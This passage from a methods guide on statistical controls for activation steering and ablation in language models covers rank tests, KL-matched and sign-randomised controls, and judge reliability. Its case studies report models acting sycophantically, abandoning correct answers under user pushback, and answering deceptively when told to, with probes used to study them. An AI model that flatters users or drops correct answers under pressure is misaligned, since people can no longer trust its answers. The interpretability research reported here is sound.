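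r ∝ Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

Subtracting within a pair removes much of what the two texts share, such as their topic. The concept therefore makes up a larger part of what is left, and the shuffled direction can contain a lot of it.

*SteerCheck* used paired examples and compared the target direction with 320 directions from each of three families. It preregistered the sign-randomised family as the strongest of the three because that family keeps the pairs, the geometry of the activations, the fitting method and the scale, and is meant to remove only the consistent link with the labels.

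| Family in *SteerCheck* | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat the target's 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with target | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The target direction beat the first two families on average effect at the study's strict threshold, but not the third. However, the four sign-randomised directions that beat the target had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were near-copies of it.

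This overlap may seem odd, since random signs should cancel the concept out. They do, but they cancel most of everything else as well. With n pairs, the component of the shuffled average along v has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·v)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The length of the whole shuffled average is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Scaling the vector to length one divides the first by the second, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

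A = rms(dᵢ·v) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the overlap. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. In simulations across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

These cosines depend only on how the directions were built, so they apply equally to ablation. Adding a vector that points partly away from the target pushes the behaviour the other way, but ablating r and ablating −r are the same operation, so overlap of either sign removes some of the target. If v is the difference of means, behaviour prompts differ from neutral text on average only along v. When r has a cosine of ρ with v, ablating r to the neutral mean removes a fraction ρ² of that average difference along v. Because the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.577, this fraction averages one third. About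 half of the controls would have a cosine beyond ±0.5 and would remove at least a quarter of the difference.

If the behaviour depends on v, such a control will probably weaken it too, and subtracting the control's effect will understate the effect specific to v. This may partly explain why shuffled labels did so well in *What Would Falsify It?*. Failing to beat a shuffled control is therefore weak evidence against the target unless the cosines are small.

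Small overlaps should matter less in ablation than in steering. In *SteerCheck*, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the target produced 73% of the target's effect when added. Ablating a direction with that cosine removes only 9% of the average difference. Ablation may therefore distinguish the target from nearby directions better than steering does, although no result here tests that directly.

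Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs reduces the overlap. The average difference shared by all pairs then cancels completely, so only variation between pairs can produce overlap. *SteerCheck* used a version of this in a later experiment, with eight swaps in every block of 16 pairs. A vector for continuing English text in French beat all three families in both models tested, so a real effect can pass strict controls. However, that result was sensitive to small departures from the assumption that the labels within each pair were interchangeable.

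Subtracting r's component along v, as for the redirected edit, removes all the overlap, but the control is then no longer a direction the fitting method would produce from shuffled labels. In either case, reporting the cosines takes no extra model runs.

### What an average near zero can hide

*How Far Can You Steer?* tested vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It chose a layer and strength for each vector, which gave 109 distinct settings, and then compared each setting with 20 directions from each of three families. It measured the change in the probability of the intended answer, out of two options, on questions not used to choose the setting. The steering vectors raised that probability by 0.124 on average.

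| Control in *How Far Can You Steer?* | Average gain, range over the four models | Settings where the target beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal KL on unrelated prompts | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

All three averages are near zero, so none of these generic explanations accounts for the mean gain. But the target beat the shuffled controls much less consistently than the random ones. In Llama 3.1, it beat the shuffled controls at only 17 of 32 settings, though the 97.5th percentile is a rough guide with just 20 draws. Overlap with the target would explain this pattern, because shuffled vectors that point partly toward the target and those that point partly away have effects that cancel in the average but widen the spread. Ablating a direction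 has the same effect whichever sign it has, so these effects wouldn't cancel in an ablation, and the average for shuffled controls could be well above zero.

### Directions learned for unrelated concepts

Removing any meaningful direction might disrupt the behaviour, and random and shuffled directions can't rule this out. To test it, the researcher fits directions for other concepts using the same method, layer and number of examples. If the behaviour is asking clarifying questions, these concepts might be whether a text is about sport or in the past tense. These control directions are meaningful, like the target direction, but represent different concepts.

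*How Far Can You Steer?* provides some evidence on how strict this test is. It added each behaviour's vector and measured the effect on the other six behaviours at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Every vector was 20% as long as a typical activation. About 42% of the way through the models, the other behaviour's probability changed by 0.036 on average, ignoring sign. At the other six depths, the average change was between 0.006 and 0.016.

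In three of the four models, steering worked best at layers between 35 and 52% of the way through. Directions for other concepts may therefore have their largest side effects at about the depths where researchers want to test the target, so these controls should use the target's layer.

A concept whose direction has a low cosine with the target may still be related to it. Across the 1,176 measurements, the signed cosine correlated only weakly with the signed effect, at 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04, so a small cosine hardly predicted a small effect. It is safer to use several concepts and report the result for each. If ablating one of them changes the behaviour as much as ablating the target does, that concept may be related to the behaviour. The target's effect would then be real but not unique to it.

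### Matching the disturbance of neutral text

Researchers can also make a random control stricter by adjusting its strength. They measure the KL divergence that the target's edit causes on neutral or unrelated prompts, then rescale each random edit until it causes the same KL divergence. This rules out the explanation that any edit disturbing the model's output this much would change the behaviour.

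*SteerCheck* gives the mathematics for small edits. If the edit has size a along a unit direction r, then

KL ≈ ½ a² rᵀFr

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. If s is a score for the behaviour and ∇s is its gradient with respect to the activation, the change in the score at a fixed KL of κ is

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (r·∇s) / √(rᵀFr)

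Two directions of equal size can have very different values of rᵀFr, so one may disturb the output far more than the other. Matching KL removes that difference, so the comparison can measure its intended target, which is how much of the disturbance affects the behaviour.

The formula is only approximate, so the researcher has to search for the right size. *SteerCheck* accepted a KL between 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over 16 tokens. *How Far Can You Steer?* measured KL at a single token on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a difference of up to 10%. Neither search used results for the behaviour under test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, 94.7% of the matches succeeded, but the rate varied from above 99% in three models to 82.0% in Mistral. A researcher should report the success rate, because the directions that can't reach the required KL may differ from the rest.

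Both studies added vectors, which have the same size on every kind of text. For an ablation, the match should use the forced size, because the ordinary edit is usually smaller on neutral text than on behaviour prompts. In the invented example, pushing activations on neutral text by 6.5 along the target direction might cause a KL of 0.012, while the same push along a random direction might cause 0.003. KL grows roughly with the square of the size, so the random edit would have to be about 13 to match the target's KL. The researcher would check that size on neutral text and then use it on behaviour prompts.

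However, an edit of 13 is very large for a direction along which activations usually vary by 1, so it is best to report KL-matched controls alongside size-matched ones.

Two vectors can change a model's answer probabilities by similar amounts but differ clearly in their effect on which answer it favours. Gao and colleagues drew random vectors from the subspace that affects the choice of letter. These vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the steering vector's component in that subspace (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.091, compared with 0.103), but had only about 4% of that component's effect on which letter the model favoured.

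### Whether the direction stands for what its label says

A direction can beat its controls and still represent something other than the intended concept. Gao and colleagues fitted their vectors on questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

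Under all five new assignments, the vectors shifted the output toward the old letters more than toward the new letters with the same meaning. With the effects of random vectors of equal length subtracted, the shift on a log-probability scale was between 3.00 and 4.13 toward the old letter and between −0.97 and 2.18 toward the intended meaning. Beating random controls had therefore shown that the vectors did something specific, but not that they conveyed a judgement about social norms.

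The result varied between models and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters when Gao and colleagues also varied the symbols and the order of the options, and did so again on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels were bad, ok and good, the four models on average followed meaning under all five new assignments. The result also depended on where in the prompt the activations came from. Vectors fitted just before the question and options had 98.3% less effect on the old letters than vectors fitted just before the answer.

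The same test works for ablation. Removing a direction that represents the letter C may make the model answer C less often, whichever option C labels. If the behaviour's score counts C answers, the ablation will then seem to remove the behaviour. Repeating the ablation with the letters reassigned would reveal this without fitting a new direction.

The table lists the control that takes the least work for each rival explanation. Unless otherwise noted, the control's edit should be as large as the target's on behaviour prompts.

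| Rival explanation of the target's effect | Cheapest control that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Any edit of this size changes the behaviour | Uniformly random directions |
| Any edit that disturbs the output this much changes the behaviour | Uniformly random directions, rescaled to equal KL on neutral text at the forced size |
| Editing any direction along which activations vary a lot changes the behaviour | Directions drawn with the activations' covariance |
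| The fitting method finds an equally effective direction whatever the labels | Directions refitted with the labels swapped in half of the pairs, reported with their cosines to the target |
| Removing any meaningful concept changes the behaviour | Directions fitted in the same way for several unrelated concepts |
| The direction stands for an answer letter | The same target ablation with the letters reassigned |

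## How many control directions to draw and how to test the difference

One random direction can change the behaviour considerably, and collecting more data on it won't show whether other random directions do the same. This problem arose in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which drew only one random vector. At the two highest strengths, that vector lowered the share of social events (those that change relations between characters) by 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.2) and 7.8 points (2.7 to 12.9). The model wrote 100 stories in each condition, always from the same one-sentence request.

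Neither interval includes zero, so this vector probably reduces social events. Any disturbance of this size might have that effect, in which case most random vectors would lower the measure by about seven points. Alternatively, random vectors might shift it by about seven points in either direction, and this one happened to lower it. Distinguishing these explanations requires other random vectors, since another thousand stories with the same vector would only narrow the intervals. The study therefore describes its single direction as "a limited perturbation control". The persona-subspace study also relied on one random draw.

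### The rank test

Suppose that a researcher tests m random directions, and that b of them change the behaviour at least as much as the target does. The p-value of the rank test is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

If the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all m + 1 directions. It would come first with probability 1/(m + 1) and in the top two with probability 2/(m + 1), which gives the formula. The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one control, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. Gao and colleagues used five random vectors in their main analysis and found that their standardised effects barely depended on which one they used. That is reassuring, but five draws can't give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17).

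If b of the m controls matched the target, the p-value should be (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/m instead usually produces too many false positives. With 20 controls, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. A target that is no different from the controls has a 2/21 chance of such a result, which is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. The error matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the ones amounts to including the original result among the draws.

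The p-value applies only to the family that supplied the controls, so each family needs its own draws and its own test.

Twenty draws are also too few to locate a 97.5th percentile, the threshold in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The chance that all 20 fall below the true 97.5th percentile is 0.975²⁰, or 60%, so the estimated threshold is usually too low. A target that beats all 20 controls has p = 1/21, or 0.048, whereas it would exceed the true 97.5th percentile by chance only 2.5% of the time. A rank test needs at least 39 draws to reach 0.025. The study therefore treats its comparisons with this threshold as descriptive, though they are still informative taken together. A target no different from its controls would pass by chance at about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings, depending on how the software interpolates between draws. The steering vectors passed at 79 or more against every family.

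### Variation between directions and between prompts

A control's measured effect depends on both the direction and the prompts. If m control directions all run on the same n prompts, the variance of their average effect is approximately

τ²/m + ω²/n + σ²/(mn)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across directions, ω measures how much the effect common to all directions varies between prompts, and σ covers the remaining variation. More prompts shrink the last two terms but not τ²/m, so with a single direction the variance can't fall below τ². If τ is 3 percentage points, one control could easily be 6 points away from the average random direction. With 99 controls, variation between directions would typically shift their average by only 0.3 points.

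Drawing more control directions can't make up for having too few prompts. *SteerCheck* notes that extra draws allow smaller p-values but don't make the estimated effect on each prompt set more reliable. The stories in the narrative study all came from one prompt, so they show how much results vary when the model answers that prompt repeatedly, but not how much they would vary across prompts.

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) compared an ablation with a larger set of 50 random directions. The model was a small recurrent network that learns to predict what happens next in a simulated control task, known as a world model. Aadithiyan trained a probe to recognise when the network's predictions were worse than usual, then removed the probe's direction from 600 held-out states. The probe's score fell by 0.586. Removing a random direction instead changed the score by 0.001 on average, with a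 standard deviation of 0.026. No random direction changed it by nearly as much as the probe's direction did, so the rank test gives p = 1/51, or about 0.02.

The target's effect was about 22 standard deviations from the controls' average. This describes the size of the gap, but converting it into a tiny p-value would require assuming the shape of the distribution's far tail, which 50 draws can't reveal.

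The choice of outcome weakens this result more than the number of draws does. Removing a probe's own direction changes that probe's score almost by construction, while removing a random direction hardly affects it. The ablation had no more effect than removing random directions on two outcomes that didn't involve the probe: how far the network's predicted future diverged from what happened, and how well it reconstructed the next observation.

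Aadithiyan also repeated the experiment on five networks trained from scratch, each with its own set of controls. In all five, the ablation changed the probe's score more than the controls did, so the result did not depend on a single training run. Without new controls for each network, retraining would have shown only how much the target's effect varies between runs. Another test, on a network twice as wide, used only one random direction, so the lowest possible p-value within that network was 0.5.

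### Comparing conditions on the same prompts

The target, the controls and the unaltered model should all run on the same prompts, because some prompts elicit the behaviour far more readily than others. If each response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, McNemar's test compares two conditions using only the prompts on which they differ. For an ablation compared with the unaltered model, the test statistic is

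(lost − gained)²/(lost + gained)

where "lost" is the number of prompts on which the behaviour disappeared and "gained" the number on which it appeared. With enough such prompts, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

When the outcome is a score, a sign-flip test serves the same purpose. It takes the difference between the two conditions on each prompt, reverses the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. The narrative study used 100,000 random sets of signs and paired stories that started from the same random seed.

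A paired test against the unaltered model can show that an intervention changed the behaviour, but showing that the target direction does more than random directions still requires the rank test. In the narrative study, the random vector also passed the paired test, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.004 at the two highest strengths.

A researcher can estimate how much a result depends on the choice of prompts by resampling them. Each resample draws as many prompts as there were originally, with replacement, and the researcher recalculates the result from it. After perhaps 10,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. All the responses to one prompt have to stay together, so if a prompt appears twice in a resample, its results under the target direction and every control direction also appear twice.

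If several prompts share a document or template, the researcher should resample whole documents or templates, just as the neutral-text check counts documents rather than tokens. *How Far Can You Steer?* similarly kept different models' responses to the same prompt together when it pooled free-text results.

Missing responses can also break the pairing. In the free-text tests of *How Far Can You Steer?*, 12 of 288 sets of three responses contained one that never ended, and the study dropped all 12 sets. This kept the comparison paired but excluded prompts on which steering had disrupted the model. The narrative study instead kept stories in which its annotator found no events and scored them zero. For an ablation, it is safer to keep every prompt in the main analysis and report failed responses separately.

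### The result in the invented example

In the invented example, the researcher runs the half-dose ablation, an edit of size 6.5, on 200 prompts. The behaviour occurs on 60% of them in the unaltered model and on 35% under the target ablation. The researcher then runs 99 random-direction controls of the same size on the same prompts. The behaviour occurs on 57% of prompts on average under these controls, and on 49% under the control that lowers it most.

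The specific effect is the change under the target ablation minus the average change under the matched controls:

(60 − 35) − (60 − 57) = 22 percentage points

None of the 99 controls lowered the behaviour as far as the target did, so p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.01. The target's rate was 14 points below the lowest control's, which is also worth reporting because p would still be 0.01 if the gap were only half a point.

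A researcher who had drawn only the control at 49% would have calculated a specific effect of 14 points, with p = 0.5. A different single control might have given 25 points. The lowest of the 99 controls is 8 points below their average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points if their rates are roughly normally distributed.

Suppose the ablation removed the behaviour on 58 prompts and introduced it on 8, so that the number of prompts showing it fell from 120 to 70. McNemar's statistic is then (58 − 8)²/(58 + 8), or 37.9, far above 3.84. The 95% interval for the 25-point fall is about 18 to 32 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to about 15 to 35. An interval for the specific effect would instead require resampling the prompts together with their results under all 99 controls.

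### Choices to fix in advance

Before looking at the behaviour, the researcher should write down the layer, the dose, the control family, the number of draws, the primary outcome and any correction for multiple tests. The neutral-text check already sets the dose without using the behaviour. The number of draws should be fixed in advance because adding controls until p falls below a threshold produces too many false positives.

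The primary outcome should specify whether a rise, a fall or either would count as a finding. If the prediction is that the behaviour will fall, b counts only the controls under which it fell at least as far. If either change would count, b has to include controls with large changes in both directions. Naming one outcome in advance also prevents researchers from picking a favourable one afterwards. In Aadithiyan's experiment, for instance, the conclusion depended on whether the outcome involved the probe.

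Results on the data used to make a choice can be too optimistic. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths that appeared to lower scores on three capability tests by at most one percentage point. Of the 24 settings it selected under this limit, only 9 stayed within it on new questions, although wide confidence intervals may explain some of the failures. The average gain in behaviour barely changed, from 0.125 on the data used for selection to 0.124 on new data, across all the limits tested.

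If success on any one of several tests would count as a finding, the p-values need a correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next smallest by k − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. The correction also requires more draws, at least k/α − 1 for the smallest p-value to reach a threshold of α.

*SteerCheck* ran into this limit. With three control families and a threshold of 0.01, its initial 100 draws per family could not have given an adjusted value below 3/101, or about 0.03, so it used 320. The adjusted p-value was then 3/321, or 0.009, for the two families that the target beat, and 5/321, or 0.016, for the sign-randomised family. The correction was not strictly necessary, because the study required the target to beat all three families, which already limits false positives.

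*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used only 10,000 resamples for each of the 1,300 tests in a secondary analysis. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but Holm's method required 0.00004, so no effect, however large, could have been significant. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't treat the lack of significance as evidence of no difference.

Choosing the layer where the target has its largest effect can bias the comparison with random controls. Suppose that a researcher ablates the target at each of 10 layers, keeps the layer where the behaviour falls furthest, and runs 99 controls only there. If the target is no better than a random direction, and its effects at different layers are independent and equally variable, then the largest of the 109 effects (10 from the target and 99 from the controls) belongs to the target with probability 10/109, or about 9%, instead of the intended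 1%. Testing the chosen layer on new prompts doesn't solve this, because a random direction that happens to affect the behaviour strongly at one layer will probably do so on new prompts too. Effects at neighbouring layers are usually similar, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

The researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the layer without looking at the effect of ablation, for example by using the layer where a probe is most accurate. But ablation may do very little at that layer. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a 24-layer recurrent alternative to a transformer, to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19.

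More than one layer may qualify as "the layer where the probe is most accurate". In a four-layer Mamba that Jiang trained on brackets, the probe was perfect at more than one layer, so the choice between layers 2 and 3 varied from one training run to the next. The ablation removed 12 to 14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at layer 2 and none at layer 3. In such cases, Jiang takes the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.

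Alternatively, the researcher can run the same search on the controls as on the target. Each control is then a set of random directions, one for each candidate layer, and the researcher compares the target's largest effect with each control's largest effect. In the example with 10 layers, this takes ten times as many control runs, but the rank test is valid again. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the same principle to a search over features. It found the feature whose average activation differed most between two labelled groups, then repeated the search after each of 200 random shuffles of the labels. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 with shuffled ones, and no shuffle reached 31.55.

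## Reading a change in behaviour

In the invented example, a half-dose ablation of the target direction cut the behaviour from 60% of prompts to 35%, while the 99 size-matched controls left it at 57% on average. Neutral text stayed within the harmlessness margin, even at the forced size. These results support the claim that, in this model and on prompts like these, the behaviour partly depends on the activations' component along the target direction. Neither the size of the edit nor the kinds of general damage the researcher measured can explain the fall.

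The dependence is only partial, since more than half of the behaviour survived the ablation. The surviving behaviour may depend on the half of the coefficient that the ablation left in place, on other directions, or on later layers that write the component back. A full dose would test the first explanation, but it failed the forced-size check, so any further fall in the behaviour might come from damage to the model.

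### When matched controls change the behaviour too

In a second invented experiment, ablating the target direction again lowers the behaviour to 35%, but size-matched controls lower it to 38% on average. Plain random ablations, which have a size of only 0.5, leave it at 60%.

| Controls | Size of the edit | Behaviour under the controls | Apparent specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, size-matched | 6.5 | 57% | 22 points |
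| Second example, size-matched | 6.5 | 38% | 3 points |
| Second example, plain random | 0.5 | 60% | 25 points |

With only the plain random controls, the researcher would have reported general damage as a specific effect of 25 points. Drawing more plain controls would not have helped. If all 99 stayed near 60%, the rank test would give p = 0.01, but that result would only show that a large edit does more than a small one. If the size-matched controls vary by about 3 points, as in the first example, around 16 of the 99 would lower the behaviour to 35% or less, which gives p = 0.17.

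The second experiment shows at most that an edit of this size along most directions suppresses the behaviour. It gives no evidence that the target direction has a special role, but it doesn't rule one out. If the disturbance alone removes most of the behaviour that the edit could remove, little is left for a specific effect to change. Repeating the experiment at a lower dose, where the controls do less, might separate the specific effect from the disturbance.

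The neutral-text results could be the same in both experiments, because a disturbance that hardly affects ordinary prose may still disrupt a behaviour that requires several steps, such as noticing a missing detail and then asking about it.

### When the ablation damages neutral text

If the ablation fails the neutral-text check, it has damaged the model more generally, and that damage may be why the behaviour fell. But if ablating the target direction reduces the behaviour much more than control ablations that harm performance on neutral text equally, that amount of general damage is not enough to explain the result.

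An ablation that damages the model can easily stop it from following a format or asking a sensible question, but the damage rarely turns wrong answers into right ones. A gain in a skill is therefore better evidence of a specific effect than a loss of the same size. Outcomes such as "did not ask a question" or "did not agree with the user" are weak evidence, because a broken response also meets them.

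### When the controls push the other way

Suppose instead that the target lowers the behaviour to 35% and the size-matched controls raise it to 66%. The specific effect is then

(60 − 35) − (60 − 66) = 31 percentage points

The 31-point contrast between the target and the average control is larger than the 25-point fall that ablating the target caused. The extra 6 points are part of the target's effect only if ablating the target also produced the controls' upward push, and if the two effects simply add. The experiment can't test either assumption. The safest conclusion is that a disturbance of this size doesn't explain the fall, since the controls raised the behaviour on average. The researcher should report both the 25-point change and the 31-point contrast, along with the individual control results, because an average of 66% could include a few controls that lowered the behaviour sharply.

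### How much published controls rule out

Three ablation studies from 2026 found an effect when they ablated the target but none under their main control. In each study, the control leaves other explanations possible.

In Jalal-Kamali's two runs, ablating the direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in the first and from 23 to 5 in the second. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23. In the first run, 14 prompts stopped producing a question and 2 started, and in the second, 18 stopped and none started. The directions fitted on the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so both runs tested nearly the same direction. These results make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out general disturbance.

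The paper's "equal norm" for the random direction refers to the length of the vectors, not the amount removed. At layer 40, the median activation has a length of 12.1, so its component along a random direction is typically about 12.1/√8,192, or 0.13. The smallest vector added at that layer in the same study's steering experiment had a length of 3, more than twenty times as long. The random ablation may therefore resemble the plain random control in the second invented example, which was too small to change anything.

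A size-matched control, such as the redirected edit, would settle this. If the number of questions stayed near 21 and 23 under that control, that would be much stronger evidence for a specific effect. If it fell to about 9 and 5, disturbance would be enough to explain the result. It would also help to know what the model did on the 32 prompts that no longer produced a question, since ordinary and incoherent replies are both counted as not asking one.

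Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used an outcome that damage to the model is less likely to produce. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model that tends to accept falsehoods when a question takes them for granted, such as one about the population of "London, capital of France". They collected 25 wrong answers where the correct word was among the model's top ten candidates at some intermediate layer. They removed the direction associated with the false word at layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again.

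| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Texts changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Correct word | 0 | 12 |

The target ablation also partly corrected five answers and made three worse. In those three, the model stopped answering a question it had previously answered wrongly but informatively.

The random ablation changed only 7 texts, compared with 22 for the target, so it was probably a much weaker disturbance. Davide and Collovà answer this objection with the correct-word control, whose effect on the text they call comparable to the target's, but it changed only 12 texts, about half as many. This control also could hardly have corrected an answer, because removing the correct word's direction usually stops the model from writing that word. In a separate test on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, it eliminated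 the word from 99 of the answers. The control therefore can't show whether a disturbance as large as the target's would make the model write the correct word.

Even so, 11 corrections are hard to attribute to damage. The more serious uncertainty is what the direction does. The edits were in fairly late layers, and removing the direction that the output layer uses to score the false word worked about as well. The ablation may have only made the model less likely to write the false word, so that it wrote its next candidate instead. Forbidding that word during generation, without changing the activations, would test this. If that corrected as many answers, the ablation experiment would show that the model had the right answer available, but not how the false premise had overridden it.

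The third study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, examined whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. It fitted a direction in each of eight models and required each direction to separate capitulation from resistance on held-out questions with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then ablated three of these directions.

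| Model | Separation score | Change in abandoned correct answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The direction that failed validation served as the negative control. Removing it had no clear effect, so the study concludes that the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B removed a specific mechanism instead of generally disturbing the model.

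This control is weak, partly because it comes from a much smaller model, which may respond differently to the same disturbance. Its interval also includes −4.8, the effect found in the larger model. The difference between the two estimates is −2.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +3 if they are independent and roughly normal, so the data don't show that the two ablations had different effects. A direction that separates the classes poorly may also account for less of the activation, in which case ablating it would change the activation less. Ablating random directions of matched size in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a better test.

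The study concludes only that the direction is causally implicated in capitulation in that one model. About three quarters of the capitulation remained after the ablation. Evasiveness does not explain the drop, since the share of replies that committed to no answer also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%.

### Judges and broken text

All these comparisons depend on how the responses are labelled, and automatic judges can mislabel text from a damaged model. Dang and Ngo found that two standard judges scored collapsed text in opposite directions, which was enough to produce a large apparent effect where there was none.

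Less dramatic failures can also mislead a judge. Davide and Collovà first used a language model as one of their two annotators. Across fifty judgements, it never used the label "degraded", so they replaced it with a person. Both rounds of annotation found the same 11 corrections, but the language model would have missed the harm. A simpler automatic check, which searched for the correct word, counted some answers as corrections even though they were still false or had become worse.

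A judge validated on normal responses may still be unreliable on ablated ones. In the capitulation study, the judge agreed with a human on 81% of 200 responses, but these came from two small models, and the rate might be quite different for ablated text from a larger one. The ablation software also made Llama-3.1-8B get stuck repeating itself on 13% of responses. This happened equally often with and without the ablation, so it probably did not bias the comparison. If only the ablated model had repeated itself, the way the judge scored the repetition could have produced an effect of several points.

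Scoring also needs a rule for responses that contain no answer. The capitulation study compared emotional and simple objections in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Emotional objections appeared less effective when only wrong answers counted as capitulation (an odds ratio of 0.41) and more effective when withdrawn and unclear answers also counted (1.47), although the second result was not statistically significant.

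A researcher can limit these errors by having people mark a sample of responses as coherent or broken, without knowing which condition each came from, before anyone scores the behaviour. The researcher can then calculate how much the broken responses could change the result. Suppose 20 of the 200 responses under the target ablation in the first invented example were broken, and the judge scored them all as not showing the behaviour. Counting them as showing it would raise the rate from 35% to 45% and reduce the specific effect from 22 points to 12. If the conclusion holds under both counts, it doesn't depend on how the judge scored broken text.

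### Other directions and correlated concepts

The target direction may be one of several that support the behaviour, even if it passes every control and people have checked the labels. Random controls can't reveal the others, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with any of them. One way to look for them is to fit a second direction perpendicular to the first and test it in the same way. If ablating the second direction also reduces the behaviour, the first is not unique, though its effect is still real.

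The direction may also represent a concept that only occurs alongside the behaviour in the data. Llama's clarifying questions tended to follow ambiguous requests, so the fitted direction may partly represent ambiguity. Ablating it might then reduce questions by removing information about ambiguity, not by disabling a mechanism for asking them. Comparing equally ambiguous requests that do and don't lead to questions would help to separate the two explanations.

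In the capitulation study, the two responses compared for each question always followed different kinds of pushback, so the direction could partly represent the user's wording. To check this, the researchers fitted a separate direction within each kind of pushback. If the original direction had mainly represented wording, these new directions should have been nearly perpendicular to one another. All 46 cosine similarities between them across the eight models were positive, so they share something. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the similarities ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so some of the directions overlap only slightly.

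In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe direction affect the output. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe direction for truth at layer 20. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affected behaviour. They then used a sparse autoencoder to remove 16 features at a time.

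| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment with the probe and strength of activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Aligned with the probe and influential on the answer, judged by gradients | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its reading three times as much as the gradient-selected ones but changed only half as many answers. Alignment alone is a poor guide partly because a feature contributes to the probe's reading only when it is active, so one that is usually off can hardly matter even if it points almost exactly along the probe direction.

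The random features are a weak control, since removing them barely changed the model's predictions. The comparison between the aligned and gradient-selected features is more convincing. Removing the gradient-selected features changed more answers, even though they accounted for 5.7% of the activation's length and the aligned ones for 13.9%, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. However, the results come from one layer of one model.

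The changed answers also raise doubts about what the direction represents. In a test on 800 statements, removing the gradient-selected features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because 710 of the original answers were "True". About 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest. The features may represent truth or, in part, a tendency to answer "True". The study's coherence check can't distinguish these, since it only requires the model to answer with one of the two words.

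### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt. Suppose that the direction under study is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions:

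v = (u + w)/√2

The activations vary along u with the concept, but changes along u don't affect any later part of the model. Makelov and colleagues call this direction disconnected. They call w dormant because later parts of the model respond to changes along it, but the activations normally stay constant in that direction. Patching along v uses the variation along u to move the activation along both directions. The movement along w then changes the output, even though the model never used either direction to convey the concept.

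They wrote about patching, but the same algebra applies to ablation. Let x be how far the activation lies from its neutral-text mean along u. Since nothing varies along w, the coefficient along v is x/√2, and ablating it changes the activation by

h' − h = −(αx/2)(u + w)

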